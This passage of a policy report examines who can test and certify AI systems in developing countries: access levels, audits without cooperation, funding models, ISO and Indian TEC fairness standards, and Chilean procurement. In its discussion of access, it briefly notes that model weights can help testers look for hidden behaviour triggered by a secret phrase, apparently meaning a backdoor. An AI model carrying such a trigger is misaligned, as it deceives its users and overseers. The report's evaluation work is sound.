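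Even so, being able to run the models matters for later testing. If a phone company in Nairobi adopted one of the tested agents, Kenya's institute would want to run its fraud tasks again on the new version. The reports do not document any right for Kenya to do that with the exercise's tools. The ten-language exercise would be easier to repeat because anyone can download the two models it tested, but Kenya would still need the prompts and enough computing power.

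Adan and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their 12 projects are those with good public documentation, so they are not a representative sample of African testing. An institute may have done work that nobody reported. Seven of the 29 records list no role, because the report on the first exercise named only its three leaders. Kenya's part in two of the exercises also appears among the 12 African projects, so the second set of results does not independently confirm the first.

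The link between resources and independence is also partly true by definition. The researchers count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, so a team without control of its resources could hardly score high. In the cases themselves, good design never made up for lacking that control. The ratings also depend on how the researchers treat money. They count a foundation grant as under the tester's control while it lasts, because the funder cannot withdraw it at will, but they do not treat company credits the same way. Sunbird's high rating depends on this choice, which is reasonable, though a foundation can still decline to renew a grant after an unwelcome result.

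### What the AEF-1 standard adds

AEF-1, a standard the AI Evaluator Forum issued in 2025, sets minimum conditions for individual third-party evaluations of developers' systems. According to Adan and colleagues' summary, the evaluator needs at least the freedom to put its own questions to the model, and ideally access to the model's internal workings. It also needs enough time, enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, transparent methods, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of results. PAAI instead examines whether a tester can obtain and keep such conditions.

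A university can use these conditions as a checklist when it negotiates with a developer. An offer would fail several of them if it gave two weeks' access and let the developer approve the questions and edit the report. An offer of three months' access with a free choice of questions might pass, but the university would need a renewal clause to test the next version after that access ended. PAAI draws attention to this kind of term.

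Eight of the 12 African projects involved an African evaluator who ran or contributed to tests, but none of the eight documented all the minimum conditions of the AEF-1 standard. Adan and colleagues add that few academic evaluations anywhere would do so. Sunbird and SAfriSenti came closest, and lack of money limited them more than provider restrictions did. The people who wrote the standard mostly come from well-resourced organisations, so African testers have a case for helping to write the next version.

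### What outputs can show and what needs internal access

A tester who can only send questions and read answers has *black-box access*. Such access is enough to find many faults, but not always to explain them.

| Access | What a tester can find out | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods and documents | Errors in design, such as a poor proxy or a faulty test | How the system behaves in use |
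| Answers that another institute collected | Whether those answers are safe and correct | What the model would say to different questions |
| Free questioning through an online service | Error rates, unsafe answers and gaps between languages | The cause of a failure, or rare behaviour that no question triggers |
| Past scores with people's outcomes | Missed cases and unequal effects | Harm to people missing from the records |
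| The model's weights (its trained parameters) | Some causes of failure, and results on an unchanged version | Faults in the local software, staffing or records |

People disagree about how much internal access matters. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, considers access to a model's weights particularly important for finding large-scale risks that testing through an online service cannot reveal. It supports a draft European rule that would let the European Commission examine a model's weights and hosting systems with all the access that the developer's employees have. The rule would not extend this power to local testers such as a university in Accra.

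Galdon Clavell and Magaard care more about outcomes than access, and they call the "black box" largely a myth. They have studied systems from the outside, using outcome records, evidence from the public and experiments.

The two positions mainly concern different risks. A tester needs patients' records to find out whether a hospital alert misses young women, and the model's weights would add little. But those records would not reveal whether someone had trained the model to misbehave when given a secret phrase. The weights can help a tester look for such hidden behaviour, though they do not guarantee finding it. They can also guide repairs, as internal measurements did in the study of refusals in 23 languages.

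For most local services, a university should ask for outcome records and permission to question the system freely before it asks for the model's weights. Even if the weights are open to download, the university still needs the operator's prompts, filters and library.

### Two audits without cooperation

The University of Buenos Aires and Amnesty International each tried to examine a government system from the outside. The university's Applied Artificial Intelligence Laboratory studied the system that predicts teenage pregnancy in Salta, working back from the method its developers had published. According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, the laboratory found contaminated training data and a biased database.

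In machine learning, contamination usually means that the same records, or close copies, appear in both the training data and the test. A model can then score well by memorizing them. Suppose 40 percent of test records are copies that the model always gets right, and it is right about 70 percent of the time for new people. Its reported accuracy would be about 82 percent (0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 70), which overstates how well it works for new people. An outsider can find this kind of error without access to the live system if the developers have described their method in enough detail.

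Samagra Vedika, the system in Telangana, does *entity resolution*: deciding whether records in different databases belong to the same person. If it confused two women with similar names, one might lose a welfare benefit because the other owned a car. An auditor needs a sample of the matches and a way to check them to measure how often such errors happen. Amnesty did not have access, so it published its intended method and its findings on human rights instead.

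Amnesty is a large international organisation, so money and skill were probably not the main obstacle. The Buenos Aires laboratory had a published method to work from, so it could choose its target, do the work and publish without anybody's consent. But a published method describes only one version of a system, and a government that dislikes the result can stop publishing. The method also cannot show what officials did with the predictions or what happened to the girls they concerned.

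Public payment data can sometimes fill that gap. The Indian group LibTech analysed tens of millions of wage payments under the national rural employment scheme and reported delays and rejections by caste. A local group in Telangana could also collect cases from families who had lost benefits. If it confirmed 200 wrongful refusals, it would have strong evidence of harm, but it could not calculate an error rate without the total number of people the system had checked. It would again depend on the government, or on a court, for that number.

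### Ways to organise the work

A university laboratory is quick to set up and close to the people a system affects. It can choose an unpopular subject, as the Buenos Aires laboratory did. GobLab, at the Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez in Chile, shows that one university can also examine many systems if public bodies cooperate. However, it has published its assessments as case summaries rather than full audit reports. The main weakness of university laboratories is continuity, because students graduate and volunteers get tired. A university that relies on a ministry for research money may also hesitate to criticise the ministry's software.

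In January 2025, the Indian government announced a national institute with a *hub-and-spoke* structure, in which a central body coordinates projects at universities, companies and other organisations (IndiaAI, *India Takes the Lead*, 2025). The first eight safety projects included one at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur on machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model (Press Information Bureau, 2025). A second round added five projects, including the security tool Anvil.

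The institute has been slower to produce results. In March 2026 the government magazine New India Samachar still described its tools and frameworks as under development, and that summer the government said the same of the 13 projects. The IT ministry's free tests, Inspect India Evals, are already useful to local testers. But Galdon Clavell and Magaard's 2026 list of audits in South Asia includes none by the institute, and there is no sign that the institute has since published an audit of a system in use.

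Indian commentators also see a gap. In Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026), the technology executive Chetan Mangalwedhe argues that the ability to test AI systems independently matters more than another set of principles. Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), an opinion article from October, calls for an institute as if the country did not yet have a real one. The legal position is also unsettled. The IT minister had promised a government consultation paper within a month of 8 October, but it had not appeared by 6 December, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

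The spokes could draw on people a central laboratory cannot, such as Telugu speakers in Hyderabad and doctors in Patna. But the government mission that promotes AI also hosts the institute and chooses the projects. A university spoke that found a serious fault in a state welfare system would need a clear right to publish, which a contract could establish before any test begins. India is also outside the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists ten members, including only one from Africa, Kenya, and none from South Asia, although two of the joint exercises tested models in Telugu.

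Small countries could set up a regional institute to share costs that are too high for one of them alone. At Dias's top price of $64,000 a month, renting the most powerful processors costs $768,000 a year, or $76,800 each if ten countries split it. Languages such as Swahili, Hausa and Spanish are spoken in several countries, so one good set of test questions could serve several members, with local changes for law and dialect. Patient records may have to stay in their own country, in which case the institute would have to send its software to the hospital that holds them.

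None of the 12 African projects documents a lasting organisation with its own computing power, a permanent team and a mandate of several years. Kenya's institute has the team and the mandate, but no documented computing power of its own. A regional institute could supply all three, but it could also repeat the pattern of the joint exercises, with the host country running every model while its neighbours translate. Member countries could avoid this by adopting Adan and colleagues' conditions for joint testing. Each country would lead at least one group of tasks, including the scoring, get direct access to the models, and keep the right to reuse the tools and publish separately.

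Joining a network takes fewer resources than setting up a new institute. Galdon Clavell and Magaard suggest that practitioners across developing countries pool methods, language data and tests, and a body such as the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI is well suited to organizing this. A laboratory in Lima could reuse a test from Bogotá and spend its money on local annotators. However, sharing tests doesn't give laboratories access to closed systems. Before joining any network, a laboratory should find out whether members get computing time, model access or legal help, or only meetings.

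A nearby university with a firm right to publish is probably the best choice for testing one chatbot in one district. A country that buys many systems also needs a permanent body to retest them after the first project ends. The two can work together if the permanent body pays for equipment and the university keeps control of its findings.

### Capacity, funded demand or control

Those who think developing countries have too few independent tests disagree about why. Dias, writing for the Partnership on AI, stresses a lack of capacity. Testing takes time, equipment and people who understand machine learning, statistics, law and local society. Trained staff often leave for better-paid work in richer countries. Early government budgets for AI trust and safety were about $2 million in India and $7 million in Brazil, compared with $65 million for the UK's AI institute in 2025. Dias recommends training,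 shared computing, local test data and outside funding, but recognises that weak regulation and low market demand also limit testing.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard, of Eticas, argue that testing capacity grows mainly where somebody requires evaluations and pays for them. American securities law in the 1930s, for example, created much of the modern financial audit industry. Their 13 assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region needed only small teams and modest budgets, so they do not accept that cost or technical difficulty explains the gap in capacity. They look mainly to funders to create demand for evaluations.

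Demand for outside testing is weak in richer countries too. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes charitable support for outside assessments as unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common fund. This would make testers less dependent on any one company, but the industry as a whole could still influence what they test.

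Adan and colleagues describe a *control gap*. They argue that providing more computers and credits on the same terms could increase participation without changing who has authority. Kenya's institute, for example, might get a larger role in every exercise but still be unable to decide what counts as a serious risk in Kenya, or to test for it alone.

There is some evidence for each side. Sunbird and SAfriSenti had control but lacked money to grow, which fits the first diagnosis and partly the second. One practitioner Dias interviewed said that the companies doing this work in developing countries mostly have international clients, because of rules in richer countries, which fits the case for demand. The blocked audit in Telangana fits the case for control, since neither training nor a larger budget would have opened the system to audit.

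The GIZ assessments are harder to interpret than Eticas suggests, because they show that paid demand produces assessments, but an experienced European firm did the work with local experts. Without a condition on who leads the work, new demand might mostly give foreign auditors more business. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want the regions where the systems run to keep the testing capacity, so demand alone would probably not satisfy them either.

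A development bank or foundation could compare the explanations directly. Suppose it supports 80 AI projects and assigns them at random to four groups of 20, each with a local university as a possible tester. One group continues as usual, and the others each get a different kind of help:

| Help | Expected result if this is the main shortage |
|---|---|
| Training and computing time, with no requirement to test | Universities start and publish tests without a paying client |
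| A requirement to test and money to pay for it, but no training | Local teams form and win the work |
| A guaranteed right to choose the tests, reach the system, repeat them and publish | Universities find the remaining resources themselves and publish unfavourable results |

After two or three years, the funder would count the projects with a published, locally led test that the team had repeated after the system changed. With 20 projects in each group, the funder would probably detect a rise from 20 to 60 percent, but not one from 20 to 30 percent. The funder should also record why tests did not happen, because the count would not distinguish between a laboratory that could not hire a statistician, one that never found a client and one that a ministry turned away, and each needs a different remedy.

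## Certification before there is an AI law

A laboratory with the staff, the access and the right to publish can either give the buyer its test results and let the buyer judge the system, or certify the system. In most countries without an AI law, a laboratory needs no permission to issue a certificate, and buyers do not have to accept it. The certificate's value therefore depends on how precisely the certifier words it and on who has checked the certifier.

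### What a certificate asserts

A certificate for an AI system is a statement that this version, for this use, met these requirements on this date, according to this body. A ministry might receive one for a telephone helpline for pregnant women:

> Version 3.2 of the helpline, for callers who speak Swahili in Kisumu County, met the requirements of test plan 14 on 12 November 2026, according to the university's certification office.

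If the supplier installs version 3.3, the certificate no longer covers the system in use. Even for the tested version, it does not cover callers who speak Luo or use in a second county with worse phone lines. If test plan 14 contains no security tests, the ministry has not learned whether a stranger could listen to the recordings. The certifier should therefore publish the test plan and its pass marks with the certificate.

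The plan also has to define its terms. ISO notes that one of its quality standards, ISO/IEC 25059, treats robustness as part of reliability, while many laboratories test the two separately. A buyer could easily assume that a "reliability" certificate covers use over bad phone lines when the certifier tested the system only over good ones.

Suppliers may offer several other documents that look much like a certificate:

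| Document | What the issuer vouches for | What the buyer still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Test report | A measured result, such as 6 wrong answers in 300 | Whether that is good enough |
| Rating | A position on a scale, such as 0.9 out of 1 | What the scale leaves out, and how high a score the use requires |
| Product certificate | The tested version met stated requirements | Whether those requirements suit the local use |
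| Management-system certificate | The company follows stated procedures | How any of its products behaves |

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 does not certify a system

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its work on AI. It requires the organisation to have an AI policy, give people clear responsibilities, assess risks and effects on users, audit itself, and correct what goes wrong. An auditor reads the procedures, interviews staff and checks records to see whether the organisation does these things, but does not test the AI system itself.

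Suppose a company's risk assessment accepts that 5 percent of its chatbot's medical answers in Swahili may be wrong. The company records the decision, tests every quarter, and finds that 4 percent are wrong. It could meet ISO/IEC 42001, because the standard sets no maximum error rate for medical answers. A clinic might find 4 percent far too high. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) makes a similar point about fairness, which the standard does not directly address, although organisations can use it to set up processes for dealing with bias.

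The certificate still has some uses. The farm-advice platform in Kenya and Bihar had no plan for AI-specific incidents, and a management audit could well have exposed that. But a company can have one office or product line certified and leave out the one that made the chatbot, so a buyer should check what the certificate covers.

### The chain of trust

A hospital director who receives a certificate for an alert system can check it step by step, starting with the laboratory that ran the tests. ISO/IEC 17025 sets requirements for a laboratory's competence, impartiality and consistent operation, and it applies to all kinds of testing. A developer's own laboratory can also be accredited to this standard, so an accredited test is not necessarily independent.

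ISO/IEC 17065 covers certifiers of products, processes and services. Whoever carried out the evaluation must not decide whether to grant the certificate, and the certifier may not design the product or advise the client on it. A university that helped a start-up build its chatbot should therefore not certify it, but could test it and publish the result with the connection disclosed.

If the supplier presents an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate instead, a different standard, ISO/IEC 42006, applies to the certifier. Published in 2025, it adds requirements on AI expertise to the general rules for bodies that audit management systems. A firm that meets it knows how to audit a company's handling of AI but may have no laboratory to test AI systems.

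An accreditation body, usually one per country, oversees laboratories and certifiers by sending assessors to examine their work. Some small countries share one, as Eswatini and several of its neighbours do with the Southern African Development Community Accreditation Service. Accreditation covers a defined list of tests or types of certificate. Accreditation for testing X-ray machines, for example, does not cover testing the software that reads the images. The director should therefore look the organisation up in the accreditor's register and read the list.

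Accreditation bodies also assess one another across borders, and those that pass can join agreements to recognise each other's work. These agreements began under two organisations, ILAC for laboratories and IAF for certifiers. They allow a hospital in Lusaka to accept that a laboratory in Mumbai measured something competently. The hospital would still need its own threshold, because its patients may differ from those in Mumbai.

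A certificate from an unaccredited certifier may be based on excellent work, but the buyer has to do the checks an accreditor would have done, asking about the certifier's methods, staff qualifications and funding. Few hospitals have anyone who can judge the answers.

### What ISO/IEC 17025 demands of an AI test

A laboratory that writes its own test, or uses a published one outside its intended purpose, has to show that the test measures what it is supposed to measure. This validation of the method is separate from validating the AI system. For example, the laboratory could give two teams of reviewers the same 100 chatbot answers, including 20 errors planted by a midwife. If one team finds 19 of the errors and the other finds 11, the method is not ready.

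The laboratory also has to evaluate its *measurement uncertainty*, the range within which the true value probably lies. Suppose reviewers find 6 wrong answers in 300 independent questions. The measured error rate is 2 percent, but by the calculation used for reliability claims the true rate could be as high as about 3.9 percent. If the requirement is "below 3 percent", the laboratory needs a *decision rule*, set in advance, for taking this uncertainty into account. Under a lenient rule, the chatbot passes because the measured rate is below the limit. Under a strict rule, the upper confidence limit must also be below 3 percent, so the chatbot fails. To pass, it could have made at most three errors in the 300 questions. Under ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory should document the rule when it declares that something has met a specification. For a health service, the strict rule seems the better choice.

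Besides the uncertainty from sampling, the laboratory has to allow for disagreement between reviewers and for answers that change from one try to the next, which adds to the cost.

To stay impartial, the laboratory has to keep identifying and dealing with pressures on its judgement, such as research money from the ministry whose software it is testing. For example, it could have somebody outside the project approve the pass marks.

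AI testing has particular difficulty with four of the usual expectations:

- **A stable object.** A laboratory has to identify what it tested. The supplier of an online model may change it without notice, so the laboratory may be unable to state which version gave the answers.
- **A reference.** A laboratory can check its scales against a standard weight. No comparable reference exists for a harmless answer in Yoruba, and the nearest substitute is a set of answers on which several qualified speakers agree.
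- **Other laboratories.** Laboratories normally compare results by testing the same item. A country may have only one team able to test speech recognition in its languages.
- **An agreed method.** Standards for AI tests seldom specify the questions, the measures and the pass marks.

*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) examines the lack of an agreed method for testing robustness. The right tests, measures and thresholds depend on where a system operates, and small differences between settings can require a very different procedure. The paper describes the one international robustness standard that the European Union had adopted as a highly generic overview, and questions whether the forthcoming ISO/IEC 24029-3 can supply enough detail for every context. According to CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models*, a new recommendation from the International Telecommunication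 Union (ITU) calls for reproducible methods, disclosed measures and tools that do not favour particular models when assessing foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most chatbots. These conditions are sensible for a laboratory, but someone with knowledge of the subject, such as a midwife, would still have to decide what counts as a safe answer.

A university could seek accreditation for one narrow method, such as measuring the word error rate of Swahili speech recognition on a fixed set of recordings. This would be much easier to justify than accreditation to test "AI safety", because the recordings and transcripts would serve as the reference and a second university could repeat the measurement.

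### India's fairness standard

The Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), the technical arm of India's Department of Telecommunications, has gone further than most bodies in developing countries towards a certifiable AI test. It introduced TEC 57050:2023, a standard for assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems, on 7 July 2023, as OpenGov Asia (2024) reported. Agarwal, Kumar and Nene (2025), in *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard*, describe its three steps:

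1. **Assess the risk of bias.** A questionnaire about the data, the model and the setting places the system at high, medium or low risk.
2. **Choose measures and thresholds.** The assessor picks fairness measures that suit the use and decides how large a gap between groups is acceptable.
3. **Test for bias.** The assessor calculates the measures for groups such as men and women, and tries scenarios that could arise in real use.

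A certifier would have to check the first two steps closely. Agarwal and Nene describe the questionnaire as a self-assessment, so a developer could give optimistic answers and land in a lower risk class. The thresholds reasonably vary by use, but a developer who chooses them after seeing the results can always pass. The certifier should ask for evidence behind the answers and approve the thresholds before testing starts.

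#### How the score works

The standard combines several fairness measures into a *Bias Index* for each characteristic, such as sex, and then combines the indices into one *Fairness Score*. Both come from Agarwal, Agarwal and Agarwal (2022), in *Fairness Score and Process Standardization*, which also proposed that a designated outside auditor issue fairness certificates. The paper tried out the score on open datasets, training a model on the original data and again after balancing the data for sex, race or marital status. The formulas are

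Bias Index = √[ Σ (M − M′)² ÷ n ]

Fairness Score = 1 − √[ Σ (Bias Index)² ÷ m ]

where M is the value of a measure, M′ its ideal value, n the number of measures and m the number of characteristics. The ideal is 0 for a difference between groups and 1 for a ratio. A perfectly even system scores 1.

Suppose a phone company's model decides who may buy a handset on credit. The company tests it on records from a trial in which everyone got credit, so it knows who repaid. The model would approve 60 percent of city applicants and 48 percent of rural ones, a difference of 0.12 and a ratio of 0.8. Among those who repaid, it would approve 80 percent of city applicants and 74 percent of rural ones, a difference of 0.06. The Bias Index for region is

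√[ (0.12² + 0.2² + 0.06²) ÷ 3 ] ≈ 0.14

If the index for sex is 0.02, the Fairness Score is 0.90. If the company then adds disability, also with an index of 0.02, the score rises to 0.92, even though nothing has improved for rural applicants. Leaving out a characteristic on which the system does badly also raises the score, and an assessor who doesn't test for caste bias will not find it. A certificate should therefore give the index for each characteristic and list the characteristics that nobody tested.

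#### The trial of Nishpaksh

Organisations also need software to do the calculations. With government funding, researchers at the Indraprastha Institute of Information Technology Delhi (IIIT-Delhi) built an open-source tool called Nishpaksh, which takes an assessor through the three steps and produces a report in the standard's format. In *Nishpaksh*, Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal (2026) tried the tool on COMPAS, a much-studied set of records about American criminal defendants. They trained a "fair" baseline model under a constraint meant to equalise predictions between groups. They also trained two models without such a constraint, and expected these to show racial and gender bias.

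| | "Fair" baseline | Race model | Gender model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in favourable predictions (ideal 0) | 0.187 | 0.106 | −0.287 |
| Difference in true positive rates (ideal 0) | 0.226 | 0.094 | −0.368 |
| Bias Index measured from the ideal | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Bias Index measured from the baseline | 0 | 0.20 | 0.76 |

The last two rows are calculated from the five measures the paper reports. The race model is closer to parity than the baseline on all five, although Prakash and colleagues conclude that the baseline is the closest. Swapped columns could explain the mistake. Another measure, equalized odds, adds the gap in false positives to the gap in true positives, so it cannot be smaller than the gap in true positives alone, but the paper reports a smaller value for every model.

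The tool's Bias Index also differs from the 2022 formula, so two laboratories could follow the same standard and issue different ratings. The tool replaces the ideal value with the baseline model's own value, which gives the baseline a perfect 0 however biased it is. It also divides the advantaged group's rate by the disadvantaged group's, the reverse of the 2022 formula. Inverting the ratio would change the phone company's index for region from 0.14 to 0.16.

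These may be errors in the paper rather than the software. A laboratory could check by running the tool on a small dataset with a known answer, and should do so before putting a Fairness Score on a certificate. The trial also used no Indian data, so the tool's ability to detect bias by caste or region is unproven.

#### Limits and agreements

TEC 57050:2023 covers tabular data and supervised learning. Tabular data are arranged in rows and columns, such as patient records, and in supervised learning a model learns from examples with known answers. An assessor could probably apply the standard to a hospital alert, a loan model or the childhood alert system, but not to a farm-advice chatbot, a speech recogniser or software that reads photographs of the retina. IIIT Delhi says Nishpaksh has the same limits.

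Agarwal, Kumar and Nene propose extending the standard to images, text and language models. One of their techniques swaps "he" and "she" in the test questions and checks whether a model does equally well on both versions. Another measures how closely a model associates words for jobs with words for men or women. An Indian version would need word lists in Indian languages, and categories such as caste that the original tests leave out.

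TEC has signed agreements with several universities. Its agreement with Amrita University is meant to produce tools for assessing bias risk and a framework for evaluating and certifying AI, according to Indian Bureaucracy's *MoU between Telecommunication Engineering Centre and AMRITA UNIVERSITY*. TEC already had an agreement with IIIT-Delhi, and the two signed another on 19 November 2025 covering AI in telecoms, India-specific standards and test frameworks (News On AIR's *TEC and IIIT-Delhi Sign MoU on Telecom Research* (2025)). Such agreements let universities build tools and do research, but they are not accreditation, and the published descriptions include no authority for either university to issue certificates.

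Agarwal and Nene report early-stage proposals for leading universities to set up fairness laboratories and act as independent auditors, since they are less likely than companies to have commercial conflicts of interest. Universities can have other conflicts. Avinash Agarwal of TEC helped to propose the Fairness Score, signed the Amrita agreement for TEC and co-authored the Nishpaksh paper. Such overlap is common when a standard is new and few people know the subject, but it is a good reason for an uninvolved university to check the tool.

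#### The proposed robustness rating

TEC also plans a standard for rating the robustness of AI in telecom networks and digital infrastructure. It proposed a voluntary standard and invited comments until 15 December 2024, according to *MeitY and DoT working on projects for fair AI development*. Agarwal and Nene still described it as under development in 2025. Buyers should be suspicious of any "TEC robustness rating" offered today until they have seen the published standard.

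Another TEC standard, for recording AI incidents in telecoms and critical digital infrastructure, has more formal status. It has 30 main fields, including the technology involved, the effects and the cause. In February 2026 TEC's head, Syed Tausif Abbas, said the standard was not mandatory (Digital Watch's *AI Automation in Telecom* (2026)). In April the government notified it under the Telecommunications Act. The notice, in The Gazette of India (2026), also covers one other standard, for small cable ducts, but not the fairness standard. It does not require anyone to report incidents.

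In October 2026 India's telecom regulator proposed making operators answerable for failures of the AI they use, including AI they buy from vendors, according to Hindustan Times' *TRAI wants telcos to report serious AI failures to the regulator* (2026). EconoTimes' *India’s TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities* (2026) reports that the draft would also require approval before use, with comments due by 27 November. An operator that has to answer for a vendor's model would have good reason to ask for test results.

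### A precedent from 5G security

India already has a working system of designated laboratories for another technology, telecoms. In October 2025, a laboratory run by IIT Madras Pravartak Technologies Foundation became the first in the country authorised by the government to test the security of the 5G core function that manages phones' access and movement (The Week's *IIT-Madras Pravartak becomes India's first lab to get telecom dept's nod* (2025)). The authorisation also covers "Group-I" devices, which include 21 core network functions.

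According to official slides published by the IoT Security Foundation (2024), the National Centre for Communication Security writes security requirements for each type of telecom equipment after consulting manufacturers, laboratories, universities and others. Under the scheme the slides describe, public and private laboratories can apply to test against these requirements, and the centre designates a laboratory only after evaluating its application and competence. The scheme falls under rules that make testing and certification of telecom equipment mandatory, as Careers360's *IIT Madras Pravartak becomes India's first lab to get approval* explains. Manufacturers therefore have to use a designated laboratory, so these laboratories can expect paying clients.

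An AI scheme could copy the narrow authorisations. The government approved the IIT Madras laboratory for particular functions and devices, with written requirements for them, and an AI laboratory could start with Hindi speech recognition for payments. But network equipment follows detailed technical specifications, so a tester often knows the correct response to a message, whereas a chatbot can answer well in many ways and a laboratory needs people to judge its answers. There is also no legal duty to have AI systems certified. The fairness standard has a published procedure, a tool and willing universities, but two years after its release Agarwal and Nene reported only discussions about certification.

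### The centre in Eswatini

On 27 October 2026 the Eswatini Standards Authority (ESWASA) and AICE Africa, the organisation whose data protection costs came up earlier, launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence in Mbabane. Most of it is still a plan, as allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026) makes clear:

| Part of the centre | Status at launch |
|---|---|
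| Changes to ESWASA's own operations | First priority |
| EswasaOne, an AI platform for standards information, certification and inspection | In development |
| Training for auditors, regulators and standards officers | Intended |
| Laboratory to test AI against local languages, data and infrastructure | Proposed |
| Certification services | Under exploration, dependent on validated methods, qualified staff and accreditation |
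| Regional summit | Planned for July 2027 |

It is sensible for a standards body to validate a test before it certifies chatbots, because otherwise its certificates would rest only on its reputation. The centre plans to draw on ISO/IEC 42001 and on ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on managing AI risks. Neither contains a test for siSwati speech recognition, so the laboratory would have to develop its own methods or adapt someone else's.

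The partners will also need to separate their roles. AICE Africa is to contribute technical implementation as well as governance expertise. If it builds AI systems for ESWASA or other clients, a body other than the centre should certify them. The centre could still usefully test EswasaOne first, publishing the results without issuing a certificate.

One practical reason for a small country to start certifying AI before it has an AI law is to rely less on outside institutions to evaluate the AI it uses, which John Kamara, AICE Africa's chief executive, wants for the whole continent. A laboratory in Mbabane could also serve neighbouring countries that use the same accreditation service. It would probably have to, since Eswatini alone may not produce enough requests to keep a specialist team busy.

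### Objections to certifying now

A certificate may mislead the people it is meant to help. A clinic manager who sees "certified" on a brochure may take it to mean "safe", even if the certificate only covers the supplier's office procedures. The certifier can reduce this risk by stating the certified use, the version and the main untested risks on the front page, and by keeping a public register of valid certificates. It can also test the certificate by showing it to 30 managers and asking whether it covers Luo speakers or the next software update. If ten get this wrong, the certifier should rewrite it. Misreading is harder to prevent when the certificate gives a single score, because buyers will compare 0.92 with 0.90 regardless of any caveats in the small print.

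Certificates also go out of date. If a supplier changes its model every three months, a one-year certificate will describe the system in use for only the first three. The certifier can make the certificate lapse when the model, prompt or threshold changes and require the operator to report changes, but this works only if the operator knows about them. Where the supplier will not identify the version or give notice of updates, the certifier should decline to certify the system and issue a dated test report instead. An audit of the operator's procedures is more useful here, since it can check that someone retests the system after each change.

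Small companies have a stronger complaint, because the same fee takes a larger share of their revenue. A $20,000 evaluation would cost 20 percent of yearly revenue for a start-up that earns $100,000, but 0.02 percent for a company that earns $100 million. Kenyan senators raised a similar worry about the compliance duties in their country's AI bill. Public money for shared test sets would help, as would fees based on turnover and tools that start-ups can run before they pay a laboratory. Buyers can also accept a test report instead of a certificate for low-risk uses. A certificate may help an unknown local company compete with a famous foreign one, if the same laboratory tests both. But none of this removes the advantage of a company with its own compliance department, and a scheme that requires ISO/IEC 42001 as well as a product test would increase that advantage.

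Without legal authority, a certifier can refuse or withdraw a certificate, but it cannot make a ministry switch the system off. Suppliers who expect to fail need not apply, so a register of certified systems does not show how uncertified ones perform. Other suppliers may not bother to apply, since Agarwal and Nene report that AI developers who test their own systems for fairness generally do not issue even self-certifications. Contracts and funders can supply some of the pressure that a law would. Voluntary certification work also reveals which methods fail before a law makes them compulsory. It would have been much worse to discover the problems in the Nishpaksh paper after companies needed a Fairness Score to sell their products.

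### What a university can issue now

The objections mostly concern claims that go beyond the evidence, so a university should match the document to what it has in place:

| What the university has | What it can properly issue |
|---|---|
| A written method, suitable data and qualified reviewers | A dated test report on one version |
| The same, with requirements and a decision rule fixed before testing | A statement that the version met, or did not meet, those requirements |
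| ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation that covers the method | An accredited test report |
| A separate certification office that follows ISO/IEC 17065, with rules for monitoring, complaints and withdrawal | A product certificate, accredited if the accreditor has approved that type of certificate |

Most universities in developing countries could produce the first two documents this year. They should not call either one a "certificate", because buyers will assume that somebody is monitoring the system and can withdraw approval. They should also avoid the words "approved" and "safe", and not use an accreditor's logo that they earned for other tests.

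A statement of the second kind could read: "On 12 November 2026 we tested version 3.2 of the helpline with 300 questions in Swahili, written by midwives in Kisumu County. Two answers were wrong. The helpline met the requirement set before the test, an error rate below 3 percent with 95 percent confidence. We did not test it in Luo, over poor phone lines or for security. This statement does not cover later versions." The university should attach the questions it can release without spoiling future tests, name whoever paid for the test, and list any ties between its staff and the developer. A ministry could act on that statement without waiting for a law, an accreditor or a certification office.

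## Who can require a test and act on the result

A ministry can ignore a careful test report, and the university that wrote it can do little about that. For the report to matter, someone needs a *mandate*, meaning the power to require a test, see its result and impose a consequence. An institution can hold any one of these powers without the others.

| Who, and which system | Require a test | See the result | Impose a consequence |
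|---|---|---|---|
| University of Buenos Aires laboratory, pregnancy prediction in Salta | No | Yes, because it did the work itself | No |
| Chile's transparency council, systems in 18 agencies | No | Only what the agencies hand over | Not for a poor result |
| Ministry and funder, childhood alert system | Yes | Yes | Yes, but outsiders cannot tell whether they did |
| Buenos Aires courts, face recognition | Yes | Yes | Yes, by keeping the system off |

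Where no AI law grants this power, it can come from a contract, a grant, a sector regulator or a court.

### Public purchasing in Chile

A government buyer can demand a test before it pays. Chile has no general law on algorithmic decisions by the state, according to *Informe nacional de Chile*, although a 2024 study counted 117 algorithms in its public sector. The university laboratory GobLab chose to start with purchasing. It began its project on ethical algorithms in 2020 with the Inter-American Development Bank's innovation laboratory, and the state purchasing agency ChileCompra joined that year, according to Índice Latam's *Ethical Algorithms*.

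In December 2022 ChileCompra introduced a bidding template for AI projects, which agencies had to use for about a year. It required suppliers to analyse risks and check their data and models for bias. *When Purchasing AI* (Kaye, 2024) describes its use at SUSESO, the agency that hears final appeals over refused sick pay. About 80 people there had handled some 200,000 claims in a year. SUSESO used the template for two contracts, one to build a model to speed up sick-leave claims and the other to audit an existing model for work-related mental health claims. GobLab staff attended weekly meetings on the sick-leave model and advised on which variables to use. SUSESO had both models scored with GobLab's tools for measuring transparency and bias.

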